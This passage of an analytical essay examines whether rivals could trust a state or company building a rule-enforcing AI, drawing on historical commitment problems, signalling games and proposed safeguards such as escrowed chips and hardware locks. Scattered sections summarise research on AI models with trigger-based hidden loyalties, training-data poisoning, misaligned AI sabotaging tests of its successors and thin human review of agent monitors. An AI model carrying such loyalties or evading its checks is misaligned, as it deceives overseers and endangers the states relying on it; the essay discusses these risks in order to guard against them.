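North and Weingast put most weight on the last two rows, which gave the Crown a reason to respect the other limits. They also think the earlier uprising against Charles I would probably have failed if he had commanded a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did. A rule-enforcing AI would do the jobs of a standing army, a police force and a court.

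They also ask why the victorious Parliament did not behave as the king had. Part of their answer is that the royal machinery for overriding property rights no longer existed after 1641, and many people would have opposed even a small replacement because it could have grown later. The builder of a rule-enforcing AI proposes to create such machinery on a far larger scale.

The English government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s. North and Weingast take both changes as evidence that lenders believed the new promises. But Sussman and Yafeh, in a later paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, find that the extra interest lenders demanded for risk stayed high for decades after 1688 and even rose. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional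 Watershed?* (2012) defends 1688 as a turning point but credits a different set of reforms. If Sussman and Yafeh are right, lenders took decades to trust a government they could watch, sue and help to overthrow, whereas rivals would have to decide whether to trust a builder within the few years of specification time.

Federations face a related difficulty. According to *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, a centre that is too strong can intimidate the member states, and one that is too weak lets them shirk until the federation falls apart. The right institutions can sometimes avoid both dangers, but a rule-enforcing AI is by definition a strong centre.

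### Who could cheat

A builder may also include people who want different things. A government, a company, its chief executive or a few engineers could each bias the AI, perhaps without the others knowing.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might use AI to seize a country. Coups have usually needed the help of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that can do those people's jobs would remove this check. Leaders could make the systems openly loyal to themselves, or a few insiders could build in hidden loyalties that survive after others have trusted the systems with weapons. Systems that do the research on later models could pass their loyalties on to those models.

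*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) covers the technical side of hidden loyalties, which could benefit a hostile state, a company executive or any other powerful actor. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a range from narrow to broad. A narrow loyalty makes the AI take one fixed action when it meets a particular trigger. A broad one makes it keep looking for chances to help its favoured party and choose the means itself. A narrow loyalty might make a rule-enforcing AI ignore one particular invasion when given a code phrase, while a broad one might make it decide every close border dispute for the favoured party.

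Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train simple hidden loyalties into freely available models. An AI may also come to favour someone without anyone planning it. In July 2025, observers found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this.

People other than the builder might also tamper with the AI. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) deals with attackers who plant harmful examples in the training data. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists possible culprits, including foreign states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems, along with what each risks if caught. A foreign state risks damage to its diplomatic relations and perhaps sanctions, and an insider risks prosecution. These penalties depend on someone still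 being able to impose them, and an insider who secretly controlled the enforcer would have little to fear from a court.

The risk grows with the number of people who can alter the training. If twenty people could, and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of trying and succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be nearly 10 per cent. In the earlier example, a rival with nothing to gain would tolerate at most about that much risk from all causes combined.

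Even an honest government may therefore be unable to vouch for its own project, and it is getting harder to find out what happens inside such projects. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers figures that the companies have published. AI agents write more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. The company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people check about one in a million of all records, or fewer.

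People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could influence the training of its successors and sabotage the tests meant to expose them. An AI with a hidden loyalty could do the same, and officials who had seen only its reports might promise in good faith that nothing was wrong.

A government may also have little desire to find AI models that are secretly loyal to it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the only US agencies in a position to check models for hidden loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has enormous leverage over the companies that make the models. The think tank expects the executive branch to look hard for models that favour their developer or a foreign power. The executive branch has much less reason to look for models that favour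 itself, which are the ones a foreign rival would worry about most.

### Whether a rich builder would take the risk

Of the English supports, only sufficient revenue would clearly remain. A king with enough money had less need to rob his lenders, and a builder that AI has made immensely rich would likewise have less need to rob its rivals. Such a builder might keep its word, because diminishing returns could leave it little to gain from cheating, and getting caught could lead to nuclear war.

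Let *g* be what the builder would gain from a biased specification, *L* what it would lose if its rivals attacked, and *q* the chance that they discover the bias and attack in time. The builder does better on average by cheating only if

(1 − *q*)*g* > *qL*

which is the same as

*q* < *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If *g* is 1 and *L* is 100, a 1 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. If *g* is 50 instead, the chance would have to be about one in three. When the gain is small, a mild dislike of lying or fear of a whistleblower at home might also be enough.

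This is a good argument while rivals can still attack. Once they can't, *q* is zero, and any gain is worth taking unless the builder has some other reason to be honest. The rivals' protection therefore depends on finding the bias before they stand down.

Greater wealth reduces the rival's reason to attack only if the parties care less about each further gain. If every benefit in Powell's condition becomes a thousand times larger, both sides of the inequality grow a thousandfold and the rival has as much reason to attack as before. A builder that wants power over others, or as much as possible of something, still has a large *g*.

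A builder with a moral cause also has a reason to cheat, and becoming richer would not remove it. Suppose the builder is convinced that some communities mistreat their children, and it secretly writes a stricter rule than the one it agreed to. It would feel that it had done right.

Fear can tempt even a builder that wants nothing from its rivals to cheat. It may suspect that they have a hidden AI project and give itself a secret power to shut them down, just in case. In a 1953 letter, President Eisenhower worried that if the United States had to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely, the cost would drive it to war or into "some form of dictatorial government". Powell quotes the letter to show that a state that can deter an enemy may still consider war to end the threat. A secret override would look like a much easier way to end it. But rivals who discovered the override could not tell whether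 the builder meant it only for defence, and they might attack.

A builder that expects its rivals to attack no matter what the specification says has less reason to write it honestly, because honesty would not prevent the attack. Rivals who guess that the builder thinks this way have even less reason to believe its promise, so each side's distrust can justify the other's.

The argument from abundance is least reassuring about individual leaders. Powell shows that the faction in power may choose a war that is bad for its country if winning would help it stay in office. It may cheat on the specification for the same reason. Suppose whichever faction governs gets 80 per cent of the country's benefits and the opposition gets the rest. Under the agreed rules, the country would receive 60 and the present government would have an even chance of staying in power, so the government could expect 30.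 Under rules that secretly kept it in power for good, the country might expect only 50, allowing for the risk of war, but the government would get 40. The government, which controls the specification, would therefore gain 10 by cheating even though the country would lose 10.

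## Costly signals and why most of them fail here

Rivals can't rely on a builder's promise alone, because a dishonest builder would make the same promise as an honest one. States often address this problem by sending a *costly signal*, an action that shows a party's intentions because one with worse intentions would lose too much by copying it. Costly signals helped to end the Cold War, but most of them stop working when a successful deception would give the deceiver power that nobody could later resist.

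### How a concession can reassure

The political scientist Andrew Kydd gave the standard account of how states reassure each other in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Two states would both gain from cooperating, but neither knows whether the other is trustworthy. Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. One state makes a concession that an aggressor would not dare or want to make, and the other correctly concludes that the first is trustworthy.

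Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In December 1987 Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it (Brookings, 2016), and the Soviet Union gave up nearly four times as many warheads as the United States (*The INF Treaty*). A year later Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, whatever the West did. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe by 1991 (*U.N. Address*, Los Angeles Times, 1988). *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* (Los Angeles Times) estimates that these were more than 40 per cent of the Soviet tank divisions there.

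The tanks mattered because the Soviet Union would have needed them to invade Western Europe. A Soviet Union that planned to invade would have ruined its plan by withdrawing them, while one with no such plan gave up only some of its security.

Even so, the cuts did not convince everyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin ‘Gift’ of Troop Cut* (1988) reported that some American military officials feared the cuts would lull NATO into spending less. After the cuts, the Soviet Union would still have had larger conventional forces in Europe than NATO.

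Game theorists call an outcome *separating* if trustworthy and untrustworthy parties act differently, so observers can tell them apart, and *pooling* if both act alike, so observers learn nothing from the action. Which outcome occurs depends largely on how much is at stake in the first concession compared with what comes later.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this by paying 321 people, mostly students, to play Kydd's game. Two players meet twice and each time choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. In the second meeting, a benign player earns $1 if both cooperate and 67 cents for exploiting a partner who cooperates. A hostile player earns 67 cents if both cooperate and $1 for exploiting the partner. Both types earn 33 cents if neither player cooperates and nothing for cooperating alone. The first meeting has the same payoffs, scaled up or down.

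Suppose a hostile player will meet its partner twice and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the partner is benign. If the two meetings are worth the same, cooperating in the first to look benign costs the hostile player 33 cents. If the trick works, the player can earn 67 cents more in the second meeting by exploiting a trusting partner. With a one-in-three chance of success, that is worth only 22 cents on average, so the player doesn't pretend. But if the first meeting is worth only a fifth as much as the second, pretending costs less than 7 cents, and the player has good reason to try it.

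The stakes can also be too high. If the first meeting is worth more than twice as much as the second, even a benign player with the same doubts about its partner will not risk cooperating. The best first concession is therefore a moderate one.

The players behaved roughly as Kydd's theory predicts, but less reliably. Of those who cooperated in the first meeting, fewer than 60 per cent were benign at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Benign pairs reached cooperation most often at medium stakes. But when players began with little trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time at those stakes, even though in the theory the right first step can overcome any amount of distrust.

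For a rule-enforcing AI, the second meeting decides who controls the world, perhaps permanently. In the example above, the hostile player copies the benign one unless the first meeting is worth at least two-thirds as much as the second. A builder would therefore have to risk something almost as valuable as everything it could later take, and a few tank divisions would be far too little. Yoder and Haynes cite newer models in which reassurance can work even while one side is growing stronger, but building an enforcer that nobody can resist is an extreme case of this growth.

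### A builder, a rival and a signal

The signalling games in Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* have two types of builder. An *aggressive* builder would gain by using a decisive strategic advantage to crush its rival, and a *restrained* one would not. The builder knows its own type, but the rival knows only the odds. The game has three steps:

1. The builder sends a signal of size *m*, or sends none.
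2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. A war costs each side *c*.
3. If the rival has not attacked, the builder gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive builder gains *V*<sub>D</sub> by doing so and a restrained one gains nothing. The rival loses *V*, which is more than *c*.

If the builder holds back, both sides score zero before counting the cost of the signal.

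A signal can cost the builder something in four ways. James Fearon described two in 1997. A builder *ties its hands* by arranging to bear a cost later only if it breaks its promise, and it bears a *sunk cost* now, whatever it does later. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) added two more. The builder bears *instalment costs* in the future, whatever it does. It bears *reducible costs* now, but can recover them later by keeping its promise.

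Most of the standard examples of costly signals come from threats. Building a military base in an ally's territory is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an instalment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because a country that builds them recovers some of the expense if it carries out its threat and goes to war. To reassure a rival, the builder must instead take on a reducible cost that it recovers by keeping the peace.

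The table gives an aggressive builder's score for each signal.

| Signal | If the rival attacks | If the builder exploits its advantage | If the builder holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −*c* | *V*<sub>D</sub> − *m* | 0 |
| Sunk cost | −*c* − *m* | *V*<sub>D</sub> − *m* | −*m* |
| Instalment costs | −*c* | *V*<sub>D</sub> − *m* | −*m* |
| Reducible costs | −*c* − *m* | *V*<sub>D</sub> − *m* | 0 |

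A restrained builder has the same scores without the *V*<sub>D</sub>.

### Costs that an aggressive builder will happily pay

Let *c* be 10, *V*<sub>D</sub> 50 and *V* 100, and suppose the rival will attack any builder that does not pay a certain sunk cost. A restrained builder will pay up to 10, because that is what a war would cost it. An aggressive builder will pay up to 60, because peace saves it 10 and lets it gain 50 later. The aggressive builder will therefore pay any amount that the restrained one will, so the rival cannot tell them apart by whether they pay.

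Requiring a costlier signal of good faith would deter honest builders long before dishonest ones, just as raising a museum's ticket price would keep out ordinary visitors long before thieves.

Sunk costs can make a threat credible. When two states quarrel over an island, the one that wants it more is readier both to fight for it and to pay for mobilising its army, so spending is some evidence of which state will fight. The incentives are reversed for a promise of restraint, because the builder with the most to gain from being believed is the one that rivals should not believe.

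Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Once the builder has its advantage, it owes the instalments whether or not it exploits its rival, so they give it no reason to hold back. Giving poor countries free medicine every year would do a great deal of good, but an aggressive builder could afford to do it and still write the specification in its own favour.

Some spending reassures rivals even less. A builder might assign thousands of researchers to make its AI follow a specification reliably. Patell and Guest point out that governments and AI developers want this anyway, so rivals learn little from the work about how the builder plans to use the AI. An aggressive builder would especially want its AI to follow instructions.

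They accept that a sunk cost could strengthen some other promise. For example, voters might be angrier about a broken pledge if their government had spent a fortune on it. But in that case it is the voters' anger that restrains the government.

Gorbachev's cuts were more than a sunk cost because removing the tanks made an invasion less likely to succeed. In the terms of the game, it lowered *V*<sub>D</sub>. Burning roubles worth as much as the tanks would only have shown that he badly wanted the West to relax, which an aggressor would have wanted too. To do the same as Gorbachev, a builder would have to give up something it would need in order to cheat.

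### Penalties for breaking a promise

Tying hands can work if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 30, the aggressive builder in the example makes the promise, waits until it has its advantage, and then breaks the promise for a net gain of 20. With a penalty of 50 or more, it no longer gains by breaking the promise. In general, the penalty *m* must be at least *V*<sub>D</sub>.

Both types of builder then make the promise and keep it, so the rival can rely on the promise without knowing which type it faces.

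If the penalty is too small, the rival keeps its original estimate of the chance that the builder is aggressive. It will attack if that estimate is above *c*/*V*, which is 10 per cent in this example.

It is hard to find anyone who could impose a penalty as large as *V*<sub>D</sub>. A government usually commits itself by making a promise in public, so that voters or other governments will punish it for breaking its word. Patell and Guest doubt that either would punish it enough here. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gains by it. Other governments punish a cheat in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage may not need to deal with them. Its leaders would still lose something, since they would have to rule as tyrants when they could have been admired for their country's prosperity. Patell and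 Guest think this loss is probably too small to make the promise believable by itself.

They suggest that Congress could raise the penalty at home by requiring the president to consult it before using force, or to give it earlier notice of secret operations. Such a law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were expected to last more than a week. AI-controlled weapons might finish a war in an afternoon without involving any soldiers, and so fall outside a law like that.

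This kind of signal can also backfire. If the Pentagon announced new limits on secret weapons designed by AI, foreign governments might conclude that it was about to have such weapons. Patell and Guest think the benefits would probably outweigh this risk, because the announcement would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

Reducible costs need to be as large as the penalty in a tying-hands signal, but they don't depend on anyone's anger. The builder could hand over something valuable, as with money in escrow, and get it back only by behaving well. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising signals. But hardly any government has tried using it to promise restraint, and a deposit worth *V*<sub>D</sub> might be more than any government would agree to.

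Quek tested all four kinds of signal in experiments and found that each could improve credibility when the costs were high. Reducible costs also helped when they were low. These results are more encouraging than the game, in which a small deposit does not stop an aggressive builder. But people in an experiment may find a signal credible even if a determined cheat would willingly send it.

### When an aggressive builder gives itself away

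In the basic game, no signal separates an aggressive builder from a restrained one. An aggressive builder that sent no signal would be attacked and lose *c*, so it always does better by copying the restrained builder's signal. Patell and Guest found an exception when they made the aggressive builder more fearful.

An aggressive builder may worry that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival will develop a powerful AI and catch up. Let *r* be how much this worry reduces the value of leaving the advantage unused. A restrained builder has less of this worry, or none. Tying hands then separates the two types if the aggressive builder prefers an early war both to leaving its advantage unused (*c* ≤ *r*) and to making the promise, breaking it and taking the penalty (*V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m* − *c*).

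With *c* at 10 and *V*<sub>D</sub> at 50 as before, let *r* be 15 and the penalty 70. The aggressive builder has three choices:

- It can make the promise and keep it, which costs it 15.
- It can make the promise and break it, which gains 50 but incurs the penalty of 70, for a net loss of 20.
- It can refuse to promise. The rival attacks, and the builder loses 10.

It therefore refuses, while a restrained builder makes the promise and loses nothing. The rival can now tell them apart.

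If *r* were only 5, the aggressive builder would do best by making the promise and keeping it, so the rival again couldn't tell the two types apart. When the types do separate, the rival learns that it faces an aggressive builder and goes to war. A penalty that restrains both types would have kept the peace.

Adding the same fear to the sunk-cost game does not change the result, because a sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive builder would still deter the restrained one first. Reducible costs can separate the two types in much the same way as tying hands.

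### Penalties that shrink and leaders who change

A penalty that looks large enough today may be too small by the time it matters. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. If AI made a country a hundred times richer, a fine equal to a year of its present national income would be less than four days of its new income. The gain from exploiting its advantage might also have grown. Reputation could lose value too, since a state that no longer needs allies has less reason to care whether others would trust it as an ally.

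A good record may mean less for the same reason. A government that has kept its treaties for fifty years did so while other countries could punish it for breaking them.

Leaders and their aims can also change, which Patell and Guest call the *type shift problem*. Most signalling games leave this out because they assume a state's type never changes. Libya's experience shows how an assurance can fail to last. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro recount in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that before Muammar Gadhafi dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003, he asked for and got promises that Washington would not try to bring down his government. Eight years later, under a different president, American forces intervened against him. They say this arguably broke the earlier assurances.

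A small yearly risk soon adds up. If a restrained government has a 4 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year, the chance that it does so within three years is about 11.5 per cent. That is more than the 10 per cent that the rival in the example will tolerate.

Patell and Guest argue that this possibility can defeat a promise backed by a penalty. That seems too pessimistic if the penalty is as large as *V*<sub>D</sub>, because it would then restrain a newly aggressive government as well as one that had always been aggressive. The danger is greater when the penalty is smaller, or when new leaders want dominance more than anyone expected. A signal that only shows what today's leaders want is the most fragile, because a rival learns nothing from it about their successors.

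Appointing officials who have long respected other countries' sovereignty is one of these fragile signals. Regular diplomacy may help a little more. A government can give private assurances it doesn't mean, but officials who meet often have more chances to notice when the other side's aims have changed.

### When a little reassurance is enough

The hardest case for Patell and Guest is a rival who is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. They think a believable promise might then require several policies at once as well as technical breakthroughs. They think rivals will more realistically have doubts, and argue that partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack.

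For example, a rival might see a 60 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the builder would then get it, and a 40 per cent chance that the builder would exploit it. The overall risk is 12 per cent, slightly above the 10 per cent that this rival will tolerate. A signal that lowered the last figure from 40 to 33 per cent would be enough to keep the peace. If the rival were certain of the first two, the signal would have to lower the last figure to 10 per cent.

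Several weak signals together might achieve the smaller change, because an aggressive government might fail to copy them all. Its supporters might object to one, or its leaders might be careless. The game leaves out such failures, but real rivals can learn from them.

This helps the builder of a rule-enforcing AI less, however. The builder has announced that its AI will be able to overrule everybody, so it can hardly rely on rivals' doubts that the AI will work to reassure them.

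### What experiments on assurances have found

Every threat needs an assurance that those who comply will not be punished. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, a guard who shouts "One more step and I shoot" will stop an intruder only if the intruder believes that stopping will keep him from being shot. Making a threat more frightening can make the assurance less believable, which *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* calls the "assurance dilemma". A rule-enforcing AI raises the same problem, because an AI strong enough to punish every breach could also punish communities that had broken no rules.

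Cebul and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2018 survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to disputed islands administered by Japan, and promised peaceful relations in return. The researchers varied whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more.

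When China was stronger, people found its threat more believable, but their belief in its assurance was about a fifth of a point lower on a five-point scale. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam raised belief in the assurance by about a third of a point without weakening the threat, and it made people about 13 per cent less willing to resist. The good record seemed to help about as much whether China was the stronger or the weaker side.

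That last result offers a powerful builder some hope. But in the survey's scenario, China was the stronger power in only one region and would still have had to deal with the United States afterwards. The survey does not show how much people would rely on a good record if no one could ever punish the other side again.

Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, examined what a state loses by breaking a promise of peace. He asked 1,515 Americans to imagine that China or Japan had announced a huge military build-up. Some also read that the build-up went against the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. That information lowered belief in China's future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, but in Japan's by only 0.16. Americans were apparently more willing to forgive an ally than a rival.

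The damage was also limited. For instance, people who learned of the broken promise were not clearly less willing to work with the country's government. Takei concludes that reputation can help make assurances credible, but leaves open whether the prospect of reputational damage makes people believe a promise. The evidence on whether leaders are punished at home for breaking promises is mixed too. Two earlier experiments found that Americans disapprove of leaders who break a promise to stay out of a conflict or keep the peace, but Takei and a co-author could not reproduce one of the results.

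These surveys asked ordinary citizens, and leaders may judge signals differently. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) asked members of the Israeli parliament a similar question about signals of willingness to fight. Tied hands and sunk costs both affected the legislators' judgments, but how much depended on their general views of foreign policy. American officials similarly differed over Gorbachev. The National Security Archive describes the advisers George H. W. Bush was gathering in late 1988 as distinctly more sceptical of Gorbachev's motives than Reagan's had been. Some in the new administration suspected a scheme to divide the United States from its allies, according to the Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*. A builder's signal might therefore satisfy one government but not the next.

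### From a state's restraint to an enforcer's rules

Patell and Guest study whether a state would hold back from destroying other countries' sovereignty. The builder of a rule-enforcing AI instead promises to write the agreed rules and then let the AI apply them. Some of their results still hold for this promise, and others need changing.

The result on sunk and instalment costs also applies here. A builder could pay for years of conferences on one specification and still install another. The costs would be the same whichever specification it installed, so rivals could not use them to tell which one it had chosen.

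Penalties become harder to use because a biased specification may stay hidden, whereas in the game everybody can see whether the builder has exploited its advantage. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone finds the bias in time to impose a penalty, the penalty has to be ten times as large, so deterring a builder that would gain 50 would take a penalty of 500.

A state that promises restraint has to keep choosing it under every later government. An AI may ease this problem if it faithfully follows a specification that nobody can change, because later governments would no longer have the choice. The builder's aims would then have to stay honest only until the end of specification time. At a yearly risk of 4 per cent, the total risk would be well within the example rival's limit of 10 per cent if specification time lasted one year, but would exceed it if specification time lasted three.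 But a short specification time also means a sudden shift in power, which makes war more likely for the reasons that Powell gave. And if a later government can amend the specification, restraint again depends on each government's choice.

Patell and Guest also propose that the United States write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published specifications of its AI models. They think this would be a useful signal even if officials could easily get round it. A dishonest builder of a rule-enforcing AI would lose almost nothing by publishing its specification. But rivals could then compare the AI's behaviour with the published text, and the builder's own engineers could recognise an order to depart from it.

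## Devices that take the choice out of the builder's hands

A *foreclosure guarantee* makes a later betrayal impossible or very difficult, whereas a penalty only discourages it. It is like a car engine that cuts out at the speed limit, as opposed to a fine for speeding. Patell and Guest use the term for steps that would stop the United States from destroying other countries' sovereignty even if it had a decisive strategic advantage. They call the idea speculative, and most versions of it depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

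With a foreclosure guarantee, nobody needs to know how much the builder wants to cheat. In the signalling example, the penalty had to match the aggressive builder's gain of 50. A device that made exploitation impossible would work just as well if the gain were 5,000, and would still work under a later government with different aims. Even an imperfect device could help. If it stops nine attempts in ten, an attempt that would have gained 50 gains only 5 on average, and a penalty of 6 for each failed attempt is enough to deter it.

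A guarantee can cover what an AI is able to do or what it will do. For instance, the builder could leave out the ability to design new weapons, or keep it and train the AI to refuse to use it against rivals. An AI needs some dangerous abilities to enforce rules, so rivals would have to rely mostly on its refusals. They would have reason to worry, because users keep finding ways to make AI models do what their developers trained them not to do. Rivals could ask for stricter limits on the builder's other AI systems, which don't have to enforce rules. But dangerous abilities tend to emerge from general ones, and an AI that only helps with ordinary science may still discover something that leads to a weapon.

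### Valuables held abroad

A deposit in escrow restrains the builder only while the third party holds it. If the third party has to return it on a fixed date, an aggressive builder can wait until the day after.

Patell and Guest suggest that the builder deposit something it can keep using and never needs to take back. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, and run programs on them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A builder could go further and run the rule-enforcing AI itself on those chips. Seizing or destroying them would then both penalize the builder and take away the system it was cheating with.

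A fixed deposit, like a fixed penalty, matters less as the builder grows. Patell and Guest propose increasing the deposit over time, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects. But a government willing to rule the world by force might also be willing to lose those objects.

The builder could also take the deposit back by force. The host might destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed a betrayal, so the builder would have to attack the host and the victim at the same time. This is harder than attacking the victim alone, but an AI strong enough to overrule every state could probably do it. Escrow therefore protects rivals best while the AI is still fairly weak.

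### Weapons that can only defend

Defence has usually required weapons that are also useful for attack. In 1987 Eric Drexler proposed *active shields*, weapons that could sense what was happening around them and so might fire only after someone else had attacked. A rule-enforcing AI could have forces of this kind, locked until one state invaded another, so that its builder could not order them to start an invasion.

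States already put locks on some weapons. Permissive action links, for example, stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. They restrain individual officers but not the government that holds the codes.

Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the builder's arsenal and the rival had good evidence that they were genuine. They would also have to be hard to fool. The builder might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, while an invader might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Patell and Guest expect this to complicate negotiations, because each side would have a reason to argue for a test it secretly knew how to beat.

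Simpler locks are harder to fool. The United States could program a Minuteman III, one of its long-range nuclear missiles, to disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace. Such a lock depends on where the missile is, not on who started the war. It would suit the builder's ordinary forces better than the enforcer's, since an enforcer may have to enter an invader's territory to stop the invasion. An enforcer would also have to judge whether a community had pressured a member into staying, which no simple sensor could detect.

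### Punishment without a decision

Another approach is *automatic degradation*, in which a device locks or destroys some of the builder's key systems when there is strong evidence that the builder has broken its promise. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts the power to military data centres if the United States launches a first strike. Because the device would act automatically, nobody would have to find the courage to punish a much stronger state. If it shut down the systems the builder needed to finish its attack, it would come close to a foreclosure guarantee.

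The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a similar device. Normally the UN Security Council has to vote for sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Under Resolution 2231, any party to the deal could report a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them off. A permanent member could veto the attempt to keep them off, but could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. The sanctions returned automatically on paper, but states still had to carry them out, a weakness that a power switch would not have.

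A device that punishes violations automatically could also cripple a builder that had done nothing wrong, if it gave a false alarm. An override would help, but a dishonest builder would want one too. The parties could make the punishment milder, for instance by locking the systems for a week instead of destroying them, but then it would deter less.

When the device shuts down an enforcer, a false alarm harms everyone the enforcer protects. For example, if the device stops the AI on evidence that the AI is favouring its builder, a state planning to invade its neighbour would have a strong reason to forge such evidence just before invading.

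### An AI that refuses its builder's orders

The builder could also put the restraint into the AI itself. Besides publishing a specification that respects other countries' sovereignty, the builder could try to ensure that none of its AI systems would ever help violate that sovereignty. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can do this reliably yet, and are not sure it would be desirable.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) develops a version based on international law. A treaty-following AI carries out its government's instructions unless they would breach a treaty the government has named in advance. If a president ordered it to disarm a neighbouring country in breach of the treaty, it would refuse that order but continue to follow other orders.

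They think this could remove some of the usual obstacles to agreements about AI. Inspectors might not need to see every order a government gives its AI systems, which would help the government keep legitimate secrets. A promise to share the benefits of AI could hold even after the leading country no longer needed its partners. The AI would also be less likely to look for loopholes on its government's behalf.

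The idea suits a rule-enforcing AI well because the treaty could consist of the agreed rules, which the rivals would have helped to write. But a builder can cheat without ordering the AI to break the treaty. If the treaty forbids "threats to the peace", someone has to decide whether a large military exercise is one, and the builder could train the AI to slightly favor the builder's side in doubtful cases. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having AI systems apply the ordinary legal rules for interpreting treaties, or giving each treaty its own rules and a body to settle disputes. A court with judges from several countries could correct a biased reading if the AI obeyed the court.

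A more basic weakness is that the builder has the model's weights, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. A rival would need some assurance that the AI enforcing the treaty was still the one that had agreed to follow it.

### Chips that enforce agreed limits

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* are meant to provide that kind of assurance. In Part III of their series on the idea, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips that each come with a second processor, which monitors what the chip does and can block it. A secure casing disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Such chips could block the training of a model above a certain size unless it had passed agreed safety tests. They could also make it harder to run an altered copy of a rule-enforcing AI.

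Rivals would be unwise to trust a processor that the builder designed alone. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. A neutral designer trusted by every state would solve the problem, but there may not be one.

They propose that two hostile blocs each design and make a processor that does the same job. Everything passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ, so each processor stops any back door in the other from working. A country outside both blocs can rely on the pair as long as it believes that the blocs are not colluding. Both processors would need a casing that everybody trusts, perhaps one bloc's casing inside the other's. Alternatively, each bloc could make the casings for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them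 hard to open. Aarne and Petrie think the duplication might be affordable if it raised the cost of security from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

The chips would accept new rules only if all or a large share of an agreed group of states signed the change with secret digital keys, so the builder could not rewrite the rules by itself. It could leave the arrangement by making ordinary chips again, but that would take long enough for others to react.

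This protection becomes dangerous if one state secretly finds a way round the chips. If updates need every state's signature, that state can refuse to sign the one that would close the gap, and so escape the rules while they still bind everyone else. Aarne and Petrie warn that the mere possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

The chips would also be bad at detecting what they are used for. A chip can hardly detect whether it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping parcels or bombs. It might help ensure that the approved AI is running, but not that the AI's decisions are fair. The technology may also be years away.

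Rivals would also have to decide what to demand. A leading state would much rather promise not to threaten others than give up its lead. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state that accepts this promise may later be far behind in wealth and technology, just as weapons appear that nobody thought to ban. That state might do better to use its bargaining power early and demand that the leader slow down or share its AI. One way to enforce this would be to let each bloc switch off much of the other's computing power.

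### Switches in rival hands

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the most detailed plan to include such switches. It recommends a deal, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until about 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched, so nobody would have to trust a single global regulator. The group estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments adopt this plan or something like it.

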